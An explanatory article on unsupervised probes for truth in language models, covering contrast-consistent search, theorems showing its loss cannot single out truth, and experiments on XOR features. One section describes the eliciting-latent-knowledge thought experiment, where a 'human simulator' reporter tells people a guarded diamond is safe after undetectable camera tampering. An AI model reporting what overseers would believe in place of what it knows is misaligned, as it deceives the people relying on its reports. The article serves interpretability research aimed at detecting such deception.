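# Why a probe may find truth, sentiment or formatting: inductive bias and the choice among equally good probes

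## How can a probe be trained without labels, and what was it meant to find?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to find out what information the network carries at a given point in its computation. For language models, people most want a probe that can detect from those numbers whether a sentence is true, even when the text the model writes is false. Most probes learn from examples that a person has labelled. In 2022, researchers at UC Berkeley and Peking University proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

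Many other features of a text pass the same logical test. These can include the tone of a film review or the opinion of a character in the prompt. Several probes may therefore fit the training objective equally well, and whatever makes training arrive at one rather than another is called inductive bias.

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. To study a whole sentence, researchers usually take the activation at its last token.

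Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave probes their name and their usual form. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations at each layer of image classifiers, leaving the networks themselves unchanged. For a yes-or-no question, a linear probe computes the weighted sum θ·φ + b from an activation φ and applies the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output p = σ(θ·φ + b) is treated as a probability. Training adjusts only the weights θ and the offset b.

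A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and its output depends only on how far along that direction an activation lies. So the probe can find a feature only if the feature shows up along some direction. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features generally do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weaker one, and counts the success of linear probes as support for the weaker one. That success needs careful interpretation, because activations have so many dimensions that linear probes can reach high accuracy even on random control tasks, as *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Probe results also change with the optimiser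 and the regularisation.

Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent. This computes a loss, a number that is low when the probe's outputs fit the objective, then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats. Alain and Bengio note that the usual loss for a linear probe trained with labels is convex, so a run cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best solution. The CCS loss is not convex, so training with it has no such guarantee.

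### Why do without labels?

Labels come from people and record what people believe. They are the wrong training target for a probe meant to find what a model represents about a question that people get wrong.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this in a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. People train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and they supply the training answers from what they see on camera. Two different reporters fit this training. A "direct translator" reads off what the prediction model represents about the diamond, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would answer after watching the footage. On every case that people judge correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ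 when someone tampers with the camera in a way no person could notice, because the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in the training labels, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces the mistakes.

This argument is about a hypothetical system and is not a finding, but the worry behind it remains. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make models more convincing without making them more accurate. A probe trained without labels cannot copy the labeller's errors, but something else must then specify which feature it should find, and CCS uses logical consistency.

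### A contrast pair from a film review

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) insert a review, such as "I loved this movie," into a question that asks whether its sentiment is positive or negative. They then make two copies, x⁺ and x⁻, which form a contrast pair. The copy x⁺ ends with the answer "positive" and x⁻ ends with "negative". These answers are called label words. The signs indicate only the label word, so x⁺ is the true statement for this review, but x⁻ would be the true one for a hostile review. The model processes each copy separately, which yields two activations, φ⁺ and φ⁻.

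These two activations differ in at least two ways. One copy is true and the other false, but one also ends in "positive" and the other in "negative", and the second difference is a nuisance. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, where the first is 5 after "positive" and −5 after "negative", and the second is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A favourable review then gives the pair (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and a hostile review gives (5, −1) and (−5, 1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate outputs about 0.99 for every x⁺ and 0.01 for every x⁻. These outputs are confident and sum to one on every pair, but they classify every review as positive.

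To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract from each φ⁺ the mean of all the φ⁺ in the dataset, and from each φ⁻ the mean of all the φ⁻. In the example, with equal numbers of favourable and hostile reviews, the means are (5, 0) and (−5, 0). The favourable pair becomes (0, 1) and (0, −1), the hostile pair becomes (0, −1) and (0, 1), and only the second coordinate still varies. In any number of dimensions, the subtraction makes the average of θ·φ over each group zero for every θ, so a linear probe can no longer score all the "positive" copies high and all the "negative" ones low. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the step as removing the most salient feature of the differences within pairs. The subtraction removes only the average effect of the label word, so some of the effect survives if the word affects the activation differently in different reviews.

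### The loss, and what it leaves open

Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the probe's outputs on the two normalised activations. The CCS loss for one pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The first part is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could satisfy it by answering one half to everything, so the second part, the confidence term, is small only when at least one of the two outputs is close to zero. The confidence term would not do on its own either, since a probe that outputs zero for both copies brings it to zero. After training, the probability that the first label word is the right answer is the average of the two available estimates, ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)].

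| Outputs (p⁺, p⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.5 |

The first row clearly has the lowest loss, but its mirror image, (0.1, 0.9), also has a loss of 0.01 and gives the opposite answer. Reversing the sign of θ and b turns every (0.9, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.9), so each good probe has a twin with the same loss that gives the opposite answer to every question. The probe with all weights at zero is halfway between the twins, and it outputs (0.5, 0.5) and has a loss of 0.25. A convex loss cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both twins, so the CCS loss is not convex. This is why the random start can matter for CCS even when the data stay the same.

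The formula's confidence term also favors outputs near zero but not outputs near one, so (0.1, 0.1) has a loss of 0.65 while (0.9, 0.9), which is equally inconsistent, has a loss of 1.45. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, saw no reason to want this downward bias and used a symmetrical confidence term in their experiments.

Someone still has to decide which of the twins means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the predictions both ways round on the test set and reported the higher accuracy, so no probe can score below 50%. This uses the correct answers, though only to settle one binary choice. They also sketch a way to choose without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and whichever side the probe puts it on is the false side.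 They offer this as possible in principle, and it would work only if the model can evaluate such compound statements. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that in practice CCS probes are trained without labels but scored using them.

### The claim and the methods to compare it with

Burns and colleagues argue that truth follows rules of logical consistency, such as the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and that few other features a model represents will follow them. If they are right, CCS should find truth, or something close to it, by searching for a direction that behaves consistently under negation. They call what CCS finds latent knowledge, meaning what a model knows as distinct from what it outputs. They state that their argument applies only if the model can evaluate whether the input is true and actually does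 so while processing it.

They did not try to count the features in question, although their argument depends on there being few of them. They reported accuracy instead. An accuracy figure means little without a comparison, and papers in this area usually make the same few comparisons.

Zero-shot prompting gives the model a question and takes the label word with the higher probability as its answer. Some models tend to give one word a higher probability regardless of the question, so a calibrated version shifts the threshold until each word gets half the predictions.

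Subtracting one normalised activation in each pair from the other cancels whatever the two copies share. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and examples on one side of zero along it get one answer while the rest get the other. K-means sorts the differences into two clusters by distance. Neither method uses any constraint based on negation or probability, so comparing CCS with them isolates what its loss adds to the contrast pairs.

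A random probe, which keeps its untrained starting weights, gives a floor for accuracy. This floor is at least 50% because of the choice between twins. Supervised logistic regression gives a ceiling by training a linear classifier on both activations of each pair with the correct labels. Burns and colleagues measured this ceiling on held-out examples, while Farquhar and colleagues measured it on the training data, so their ceilings are not quite the same.

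### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six language models published between 2019 and 2021: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. All are now old, and GPT-J, with six billion parameters, is also small. The ten datasets covered the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topic of short texts, whether one sentence implies another, the likely ending of a story, questions about a passage, and common sense. Most datasets contributed 1,000 examples, split evenly between the two answers, and 60% of these were used for training. The averages below leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

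| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

The main result is that CCS beat calibrated prompting by four points. Without T5 the lead shrank to a little under two points, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than prompting. Still, nobody had shown before that a probe could get this far above chance from activations alone. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation in accuracy across wordings of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

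Two further experiments test more directly whether the probe had found truth. In the first, Burns and colleagues put absurdly wrong answers in front of each question, hoping the model would imitate them. On UnifiedQA, the accuracy of prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the probe tracks knowledge even when the output is wrong, but the drop may have more to do with the prompt being unusual than with the answers being false, because most of the other models hardly reacted to the prefix and a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect. In the second experiment, they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on others. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This rules out a feature peculiar to one dataset, such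 as which label word is more often correct, but not one that all ten datasets share. An obvious candidate is "what a person would answer", since people wrote the answers.

The PCA column shows that a method that ignores consistency comes within about a point of CCS on average. Burns and colleagues saw this as an encouraging sign that truth is a salient feature, one that shows strongly in the activations and is easy to find. They also found that CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, though with high variance between datasets. A single pair rules out almost no directions in the activation space, so the consistency condition cannot have picked out the right one in those cases.

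They trained each probe ten times, with a different seed (the number that fixes the starting weights) each time, and kept the run with the lowest loss. This is a sensible way to discard runs that failed to train, but it finds truth only if the truth-tracking probe has a lower loss than its competitors. It also means that readers can't see what the other nine runs found. Farquhar and colleagues later reported all 50 of their seeds for this reason. Canavan and colleagues still use much of the rest of the set-up, now on Llama 3.1. They subtract the group means and compare CCS with PCA, a random probe and a supervised ceiling.

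In the film-review dataset, the statement that a review is positive is true exactly when the review is favourable, so a probe for truth and a probe for whether the label word matches the review's tone give identical answers. High accuracy is therefore equally good evidence for both, and a low loss does not distinguish them either. Farquhar and colleagues have since proved that, for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe that tracks it achieves the best possible loss. They conclude that which feature training finds depends on inductive biases, which may vary with the prompt, the optimiser and the model.

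## Why does the loss not single out one probe?

The argument for CCS holds only if few of the features a model represents are consistent under negation. Two theorems by Farquhar and colleagues show that the loss does not make such features rare.

### Every yes-or-no feature has a perfect probe

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. For example, h could assign 1 to favourable reviews and 0 to hostile ones, or 1 to reviews with an even number of words. By Theorem 1, the probe that outputs h(q) on x⁺ and 1 − h(q) on x⁻ has the lowest possible loss, and its averaged prediction is h(q).

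Substituting these outputs into the loss proves this. The consistency term becomes [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. The confidence term becomes min(h(q), 1 − h(q))², which is also 0 because h(q) is either 0 or 1. Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a loss below 0. The averaged prediction is ½[h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q).

Suppose a dataset has four film reviews, two favourable and two hostile. Someone adds "Shed" or "Banana" at random to each review, using the same word in both copies of its contrast pair. Two of the reviews are long. The table gives the outputs (p⁺, p⁻) of three probes built as in the theorem. The first probe has h equal to 1 for favourable reviews, the second for reviews with "Shed", and the third for long reviews.

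| Review | Sentiment probe | Word probe | Length probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, "Shed", long | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Favourable, "Banana", short | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Hostile, "Shed", short | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Hostile, "Banana", long | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Average loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentiments right | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Every cell is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and both have a loss of zero. Yet the word probe and the length probe predict sentiment no better than chance. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules h for four reviews, and sentiment is one of them. Burns and colleagues trained on about 600 questions from most of their datasets, and 600 questions have 2⁶⁰⁰ possible rules, a number with 181 digits.

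Both copies of a review contain the same word, so a probe that only detected "Shed" would output (1, 1) on some pairs and (0, 0) on others, with losses of 2 and 1. To reach zero loss, the word probe has to output 1 when "positive" goes with "Shed" or "negative" goes with "Banana", and 0 otherwise. The sentiment probe likewise has to combine the label word with the tone of the review, since the tone is also the same in both copies. In general, any feature of a question gives rise to a second feature, whether the label word matches it, which always takes opposite values in the two copies.

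Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, accept that one would expect every binary variable, not just truth, to have the consistency property. They describe a contrast pair as two inputs that ideally differ only in the feature of interest. The pairs, rather than the loss, would then specify what the probe should find. This ideal is hard to meet with the film reviews, because swapping "positive" for "negative" changes whether the statement is true, but also whether the label word matches "Shed" and whether it matches the length of the review.

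### A correction to the confidence term

Theorem 1 covers probes that output exactly 0 or 1, which a sigmoid never does. A linear probe can come as close as one likes, but every trained probe has some loss left over. Theorem 2 addresses whether a truth probe could have a lower loss than the others among these imperfect probes, even though all the perfect ones have the same loss. It requires a small correction to the loss.

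The downward bias of the original confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², affects even a probe that has learned nothing and outputs the same number k for every text. Its loss is (2k − 1)² + k², or 5k² − 4k + 1. The derivative, 10k − 4, is zero at k = 0.4, where the loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. So a probe with no information gets a lower loss by outputting 0.4 than 0.5, for reasons unrelated to truth.

Roger (2023), in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, pointed out this minimum and compared trained CCS probes against it. On held-out questions, the probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2, worse than the constant answer, but still classified the questions accurately. Roger concluded that the probes had badly overfitted the training data and that their accuracy did not come from being consistent.

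Farquhar and colleagues replace the confidence term with

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

which treats an output near 1 as just as confident as an output near 0. The constant probe now does best at either 0.4 or 0.6, with a loss of 0.2 at both. Schouten and Bloem later adopted this version too. Theorem 1 holds under both versions, because its probe only ever outputs 0 and 1.

### Any probe can be turned into a probe for something else

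Any probe p induces a classifier f, where f(q) is 1 if the averaged prediction for q is above one half and 0 otherwise. According to Theorem 2, for any other yes-or-no classifier g, there is a probe p′ that induces g and has the same symmetric loss as p.

The probe p′ keeps both outputs of p on questions where f and g agree. Where they disagree, it replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. Farquhar and colleagues write this as p′ = p ⊕ (f ⊕ g), where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things is true. They extend it to numbers between 0 and 1 by setting a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a.

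The proof has to show that flipping a pair in this way leaves its loss alone and reverses its answer.

- The consistency term is the square of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1. After the flip this quantity is (1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1 = −(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1), which has the same square.
- The confidence term depends on the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The flip makes these four numbers change places, so the smallest stays the same.
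- The averaged prediction changes from ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] to ½[(1 − p⁺) + p⁻], which is one minus the old value, so it moves to the other side of one half.

The answer therefore changes on exactly those questions where f and g disagreed, and the new classifier is g.

For example, suppose a trained probe outputs (0.7, 0.1) for the favourable review that ends in "Banana". The consistency term is 0.04, the confidence term is 0.01, and the averaged prediction is 0.8, so the probe classifies the review as positive. The word probe should give the opposite answer. Flipping both outputs gives (0.3, 0.9), which leaves the two terms unchanged and lowers the averaged prediction to 0.2. Under the original confidence term, the flipped pair would have a loss of 0.13 instead of 0.05, which is why the theorem needs the correction. The original loss does break some ties, but in favour of pairs whose outputs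 sum to less than one, and nobody has offered a reason why those should be the true ones.

The published proof has a small gap. If the averaged prediction is exactly ½, one minus that prediction is also ½, so the flip changes nothing. This happens on every question for a constant probe, which always outputs the same value k, because its averaged prediction is ½[k + (1 − k)] = ½. A probe that has learned anything will almost never produce an exact tie, so the theorem holds if we exclude ties.

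Apart from that exception, the loss does not single out a truth probe among imperfect probes either. For any probe that tracks truth with some uncertainty, there is another that tracks the appended word with exactly the same uncertainty on every pair.

### Existing, being expressible and being learned

It would be easy to read these theorems as a proof that CCS does not find truth. They do not prove that, and Farquhar and colleagues are careful to say so. Three different claims are involved:

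1. A probe with optimal loss exists for the rival feature.
2. The kind of probe in use, here a linear one, can express it.
3. Training actually arrives at it.

The theorems prove only the existence claim. In them, a probe can be any function from texts to numbers, even a lookup table with a separate entry for every text. Whether a linear probe can reproduce the word probe depends on how the model's activations are arranged. Even if suitable weights exist, gradient descent from a random start may reach different ones.

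A probe that tracks truth perfectly has a loss of zero, but this too is only a claim that such a probe exists. Expecting CCS to find truth also means assuming that a linear probe can express truth and that training favours truth over anything else a linear probe can express.

This also affects how far the theorems count against Burns and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues say the theorems refute the claim that few features other than truth are consistent. But Burns and colleagues made that claim about features in a language model, while Theorem 1 covers all rules h, including billions that no model represents. To refute the claim about models, Farquhar and colleagues also need a reason to think that models represent many consistent features. They argue that a model trained on the internet would predict text better if it kept track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people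 believe, and each such set of beliefs gives a yes-or-no answer to many questions. This seems plausible, but it is a conjecture about models that the theorems do not support.

Burns had hoped that a model would represent only a few truth-like features, so that a few more bits would be enough to pick out its beliefs. Roger trained CCS probes one after another on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Over 20 rounds the average accuracy fell only slightly. Because combinations of these directions often worked as well, Roger estimated that choosing among them would take at least 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million candidates, which is far too many to check by hand. All 20 probes were fairly accurate on the same questions, though, so they are not rivals in the way that the word probe is.

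### Where the evidence has to come from

In all machine learning, a finite training set leaves open what a classifier will do on new inputs, and something other than the loss has to determine that. With labels, the loss at least determines the right answers on the training examples. CCS uses no labels, and a probe can give any pattern of answers to the training questions and still have a CCS loss of zero.

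A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth. If CCS does find truth, it must be because of its inductive bias, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no argument that this bias favours truth. That leaves experimental evidence, such as the accuracies that Burns and colleagues reported, but these are evidence only about the models, prompts and datasets they tested. The logic of the loss gives no reason to expect similar accuracies on a new model. Caution is warranted, since Canavan and colleagues later found no unsupervised method that worked reliably on datasets where some other feature was more salient than truth.

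A stricter loss could require, for instance, that the probability of "A and B" fit the probabilities of A and of B. This would rule out a probe that detects the appended word if each text received its own random word, because the word appended to "A and B" would often fail to fit the words appended to A and to B. But logical consistency does not determine which basic statements are true. Given n logically independent statements, all 2ⁿ ways of calling them true or false are consistent, and each extends consistently to every "and", "or" and "not" built from them. Farquhar and colleagues expect the beliefs of a simulated character to pass such tests for the same reason that knowledge does, but they offer this as speculation about future methods. Their theorems cover only the CCS loss.

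### A parallel from disentangled representations

Farquhar and colleagues compare their result with an earlier one from research on images. Researchers in that field often assume that a few underlying factors, such as an object's shape, colour and position, generate each picture, and they train networks to recover these factors from the pictures alone. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its coordinates. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that learning such a representation without labels is impossible in general without inductive biases on both the models and the data.

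The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that each follow the standard normal distribution. Define u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are also independent and standard normal, and they determine z₁ and z₂. So a process that starts from u and v can generate the same pictures with the same frequencies. But changing either z₁ or z₂ alone changes both u and v, so the two descriptions are entangled, and someone who sees only the pictures cannot tell which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues show that infinitely many such transformations exist whenever there are at least two independent factors, even for distributions that a rotation would change.

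They left open the possibility that the task is feasible in practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen bias can exploit. To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 models across six methods and seven datasets, with 50 seeds for each setting. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in how disentangled the results were. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. They found no reliable way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels.

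Both proofs transform a good solution into one with a different meaning without changing anything the training procedure can measure. In both cases, the practical advice is to state the inductive bias openly and not to assume that the objective determined which solution training found.

However, the theorem of Locatello and colleagues applies to any method that uses only unlabelled data, whereas Theorems 1 and 2 cover only one loss. CCS also has more than unlabelled data to work with. Its probe reads the activations of a trained model and can only draw a linear boundary through them, so many of the transformations in Theorem 2 may be unavailable to it. We can't infer from the 37% figure how much the seed matters for CCS.

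*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that unlabelled data can determine the factors under certain conditions. One is that each factor changes the data in a direction at right angles to the others. If the factors are independent, at most one may be normally distributed, which excludes the example above. If the factors may depend on one another, every combination of their values must be possible instead. Simon and colleagues' example is the position of a ball on a field, which can be described by its distances along two sides or by its distance and angle from a central point. On a rectangular field, the largest possible distance from the centre depends on the angle, so only the first description allows every combination. They present their result as a challenge to the impossibility claims, though it fits what Locatello and colleagues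 said about exploiting structure in the data.

Even a result like this would not be enough for CCS, because it would not identify which of the separated factors is truth. The theorem of Simon and colleagues does not fix the order of the factors, and it allows each factor to be replaced by an invertible function of it, even a nonlinear one. This is harmless if the goal is only to separate the factors.

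## Can a linear probe express these rival features?

The word probe constructed in Theorem 1 has zero loss, but it is a lookup table. A linear probe can match it only if the model's activations contain a suitable direction.

### Every candidate is an XOR with the label word

The two copies of a question differ only in the label word, so a CCS probe that predicts a rule h has to track the XOR of h with the label word. The intended probe does the same, with the tone of the review as h. Any argument that such combinations are too contrived for a model to represent would therefore rule out truth as well.

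To see what mean subtraction does to these combinations, write w = 1 for the copy that ends in "positive" and w = −1 for the copy that ends in "negative". Let s be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for a hostile one, and let k be 1 for "Shed" and −1 for "Banana". The product ws is 1 when the label word matches the tone and −1 when it does not, so it expresses the XOR as a number. Suppose an activation is the sum of five parts, each along its own direction:

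φ = w·u₁ + s·u₂ + k·u₃ + ws·u₄ + wk·u₅

If half the reviews are favourable and half contain "Shed", the mean of all the φ⁺ is u₁ and the mean of all the φ⁻ is −u₁. Subtracting the means removes the first part and leaves the other four untouched. (With unbalanced reviews, the subtraction also shifts the other parts, but it does not remove them.)

| Part of the activation | Between the two copies | After mean subtraction | Averaged prediction of a probe along it |
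|---|---|---|---|
| Label word, w | Changes sign | Gone | ½ for every question |
| Tone, s | Stays the same | Still there | ½ for every question |
| Appended word, k | Stays the same | Still there | ½ for every question |
| Tone × label word, ws | Changes sign | Still there | Sentiment |
| Appended word × label word, wk | Changes sign | Still there | Appended word |

Only the last two parts can give a low loss, and nothing in the CCS procedure treats them differently.

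### Two dimensions are too few, but three are enough

This assumes that the model has directions for the products, but it may have directions for w and s without having them for the products. If the activations carried only the label word and the tone, the four combinations would be the corners of a square. The true statements would be at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), on one diagonal, and the false ones would be on the other.

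No straight line separates the two diagonals. Before the sigmoid, a linear probe's score is θ₁w + θ₂s + b. The scores of the two true corners add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the two false corners. The true corners therefore cannot both score above zero while the false corners both score below it. A line can get at most three corners right, which gives 75% accuracy if all four are equally common.

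Adding a third coordinate equal to ws puts the two true corners at height 1 and the two false ones at height −1, so a horizontal plane separates them. Four corners can be labelled yes or no in 16 ways. A line on the flat square can produce 14 of these, all except the XOR and its negation, but with the third coordinate a plane can produce all 16.

### A small training set can be memorised

A linear probe can fit a rival feature in a simple way that needs no XOR direction. The calculation below is not from the published papers.

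Take N contrast pairs whose activations have d coordinates, and any rule h that gives 1 to some questions and 0 to others. Set the offset b to zero and look for weights θ such that, for every pair i,

θ·φᵢ⁺ = cᵢ and θ·φᵢ⁻ = −cᵢ

where cᵢ is positive if h is 1 for that question and negative if h is 0. These are 2N linear equations in d unknowns. Mean subtraction makes the φ⁺ add up to zero, and likewise the φ⁻, so one equation in each group follows from the rest, provided that the cᵢ also add up to zero. If h is 1 for n₁ questions and 0 for n₀, then cᵢ = 1/n₁ where h is 1 and cᵢ = −1/n₀ where h is 0 will do.

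That leaves 2N − 2 equations. If the activations are in general position, meaning they satisfy no further linear relations, a solution exists whenever 2N − 2 ≤ d. The outputs for each pair are then σ(cᵢ) and σ(−cᵢ), which sum to one, so the consistency term is zero. Multiplying θ by a large enough number pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 and brings the confidence term arbitrarily close to zero.

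For activations of width 4,096, as in the language model LLaMA3-8B, this means up to 2,049 pairs. Burns and colleagues usually trained on about 600 pairs, which need a width of only 1,198. A probe can also fit some rules on larger training sets, because the loss doesn't require exact opposites, only opposite signs once θ is large.

Such a probe may only have memorised its answers. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that supervised probes can score well by memorising the identities of words, and that researchers introduced control tasks with random labels to check for this. Memorisation may also explain why the CCS probes that Roger examined overfit so badly. Held-out questions expose it, because a probe that has memorised arbitrary answers does no better than chance on new ones. This leaves only features that generalise across questions.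 But "Shed" generalises as well as truth does if the model has a direction for its XOR with the label word.

### The exchange between Marks and Shah

Sam Marks, who studies how language models represent truth, raised this issue in an online discussion of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues. They appended random words to the questions, and CCS sometimes produced a classifier for the word. Marks could not see how this happened, since a probe that only detects the word has a high loss.

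Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the probe had learned the XOR of the appended word with the label word. Marks objected that mean subtraction should have prevented this by removing the label word. Shah answered that the subtraction removes only the label word's direction, and that the model represents the XOR along another direction, nearly at right angles to it. He had seen this in PCA plots left out of the paper. He also doubted that more normalisation would help, because on film reviews the probe CCS is meant to find is itself an XOR with the label word.

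Shah suggested that a model would have such a direction because it is useful. Given directions for two features and for their XOR, later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of the two features in a single linear step. He did not claim that this happens for all features, and thought the XOR direction might be especially useful where a statement is followed by "Yes" or "No".

Marks found the idea very hard to believe and began a set of experiments to prove Shah wrong. In January 2024 he published them and reported that Shah was right.

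### XORs of unrelated features

Marks used LLaMA-2-13B and about 3,000 short statements about where cities are, half of them negations of the other half. He put "Alice:" in front of some statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, giving each statement and its negation the same name. Each text then had three yes-or-no features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He took the layer 14 activations at the final full stop, trained logistic regression on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest.

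The probes for XORs were perfect or very nearly perfect on the test set, even for the XOR of "Alice" with "not", which is hard to imagine a use for. The result held when Marks moved the names to the end of the statement, and also for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

In a variation close to the CCS set-up, Marks subtracted the mean activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the affirmative ones. Linear probes could then no longer detect "not", but they could still detect its XOR with "Alice" and its XOR with truth. If we treat each statement and its negation as a contrast pair, with "not" as the label word, then "Alice" XOR "not" takes opposite values in the two members. A linear probe can still read this feature on new statements after the mean subtraction. So in this model, some linear probe has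 low CCS loss and classifies texts by whether they begin with "Alice".

The training set had about 2,400 texts and the activations had 5,120 coordinates, so a linear probe could have fitted almost any training labels, and test accuracy is the relevant measure. Marks also ran a control, which showed that high dimension alone does not explain the result. He shuffled the weights within each part of the model, which destroys what it has learned but preserves many statistical properties of the weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" in the shuffled model, but their accuracy on the XOR of the two did not exceed the 75% that a line through the square achieves anyway.

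The test set was not fully independent of the training set, and some accuracies in the shuffled model were below 50%. Marks thought this came from splitting a small, balanced dataset. If most of the true statements about India happen to land in the training set, the ones left for testing are mostly false, and a probe that has learned to call statements about India true does worse than chance on them. He repeated the test on 10,000 texts as a check.

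Models do not make the XOR of every combination of features linearly readable. Another researcher tested "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews on a different model. Probes reached over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR, which the researcher described as a low-confidence result. A reader of Marks's results also proved that making all the XORs of N features linearly readable takes roughly 2^(N/2) dimensions, since there are about 2ᴺ of them when combinations of three or more are counted. A model with a width of 4,096 therefore cannot do this for 25 features.

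### Why would a model represent a useless XOR?

Some XORs are clearly useful. For example, the truth of "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" is the XOR of whether Oslo is in Venezuela and whether the sentence contains "not". *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) reports evidence that models use a feature of this type. The task was to decide whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither when either may contain a negation. The experiments changed parts of the activations and observed the effect on the answer. One part represented whether the two sentences describe the same event. Another represented whether they have the same polarity (affirmative or negated), which amounts to an XOR of their polarities. Changing both parts together produced the predicted answers more reliably than changing either alone. This is better evidence that models use the feature than a probe can give,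 but it covers only two models, and the controls do not fully rule out that the second part represents the answer the model is about to give.

Usefulness does not so easily explain "Alice" XOR "not". One suggestion is that early layers compute many combinations before anything determines which of them later layers will need. The other explanations treat the XOR as a by-product. They rest on a simple identity for features coded as 0 and 1:

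a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

The product ab is 1 only if both features are present, so it is their AND. If the model has a separate direction for the AND, a linear probe can compute the XOR by combining that direction with the directions for a and b. Some ANDs are useful for a model to compute, such as Marks's example of the first name "Michael" with the last name "Jordan". For "Alice" and "not", he guessed that many features, each slightly correlated with the AND, might add up to a readable signal. He thought this more likely than the alternatives, but said it would be surprising for the signal to be so clean.

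A commenter proposed that features interfere with one another. If the same attention heads or neurons help compute both "Alice" and "not", the vector for "Alice" changes slightly when "not" is present. That change appears only when both features are present, so it is a direction for their AND. In a similar experiment with small random networks, Roger found that XORs became readable when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when it contained only one.

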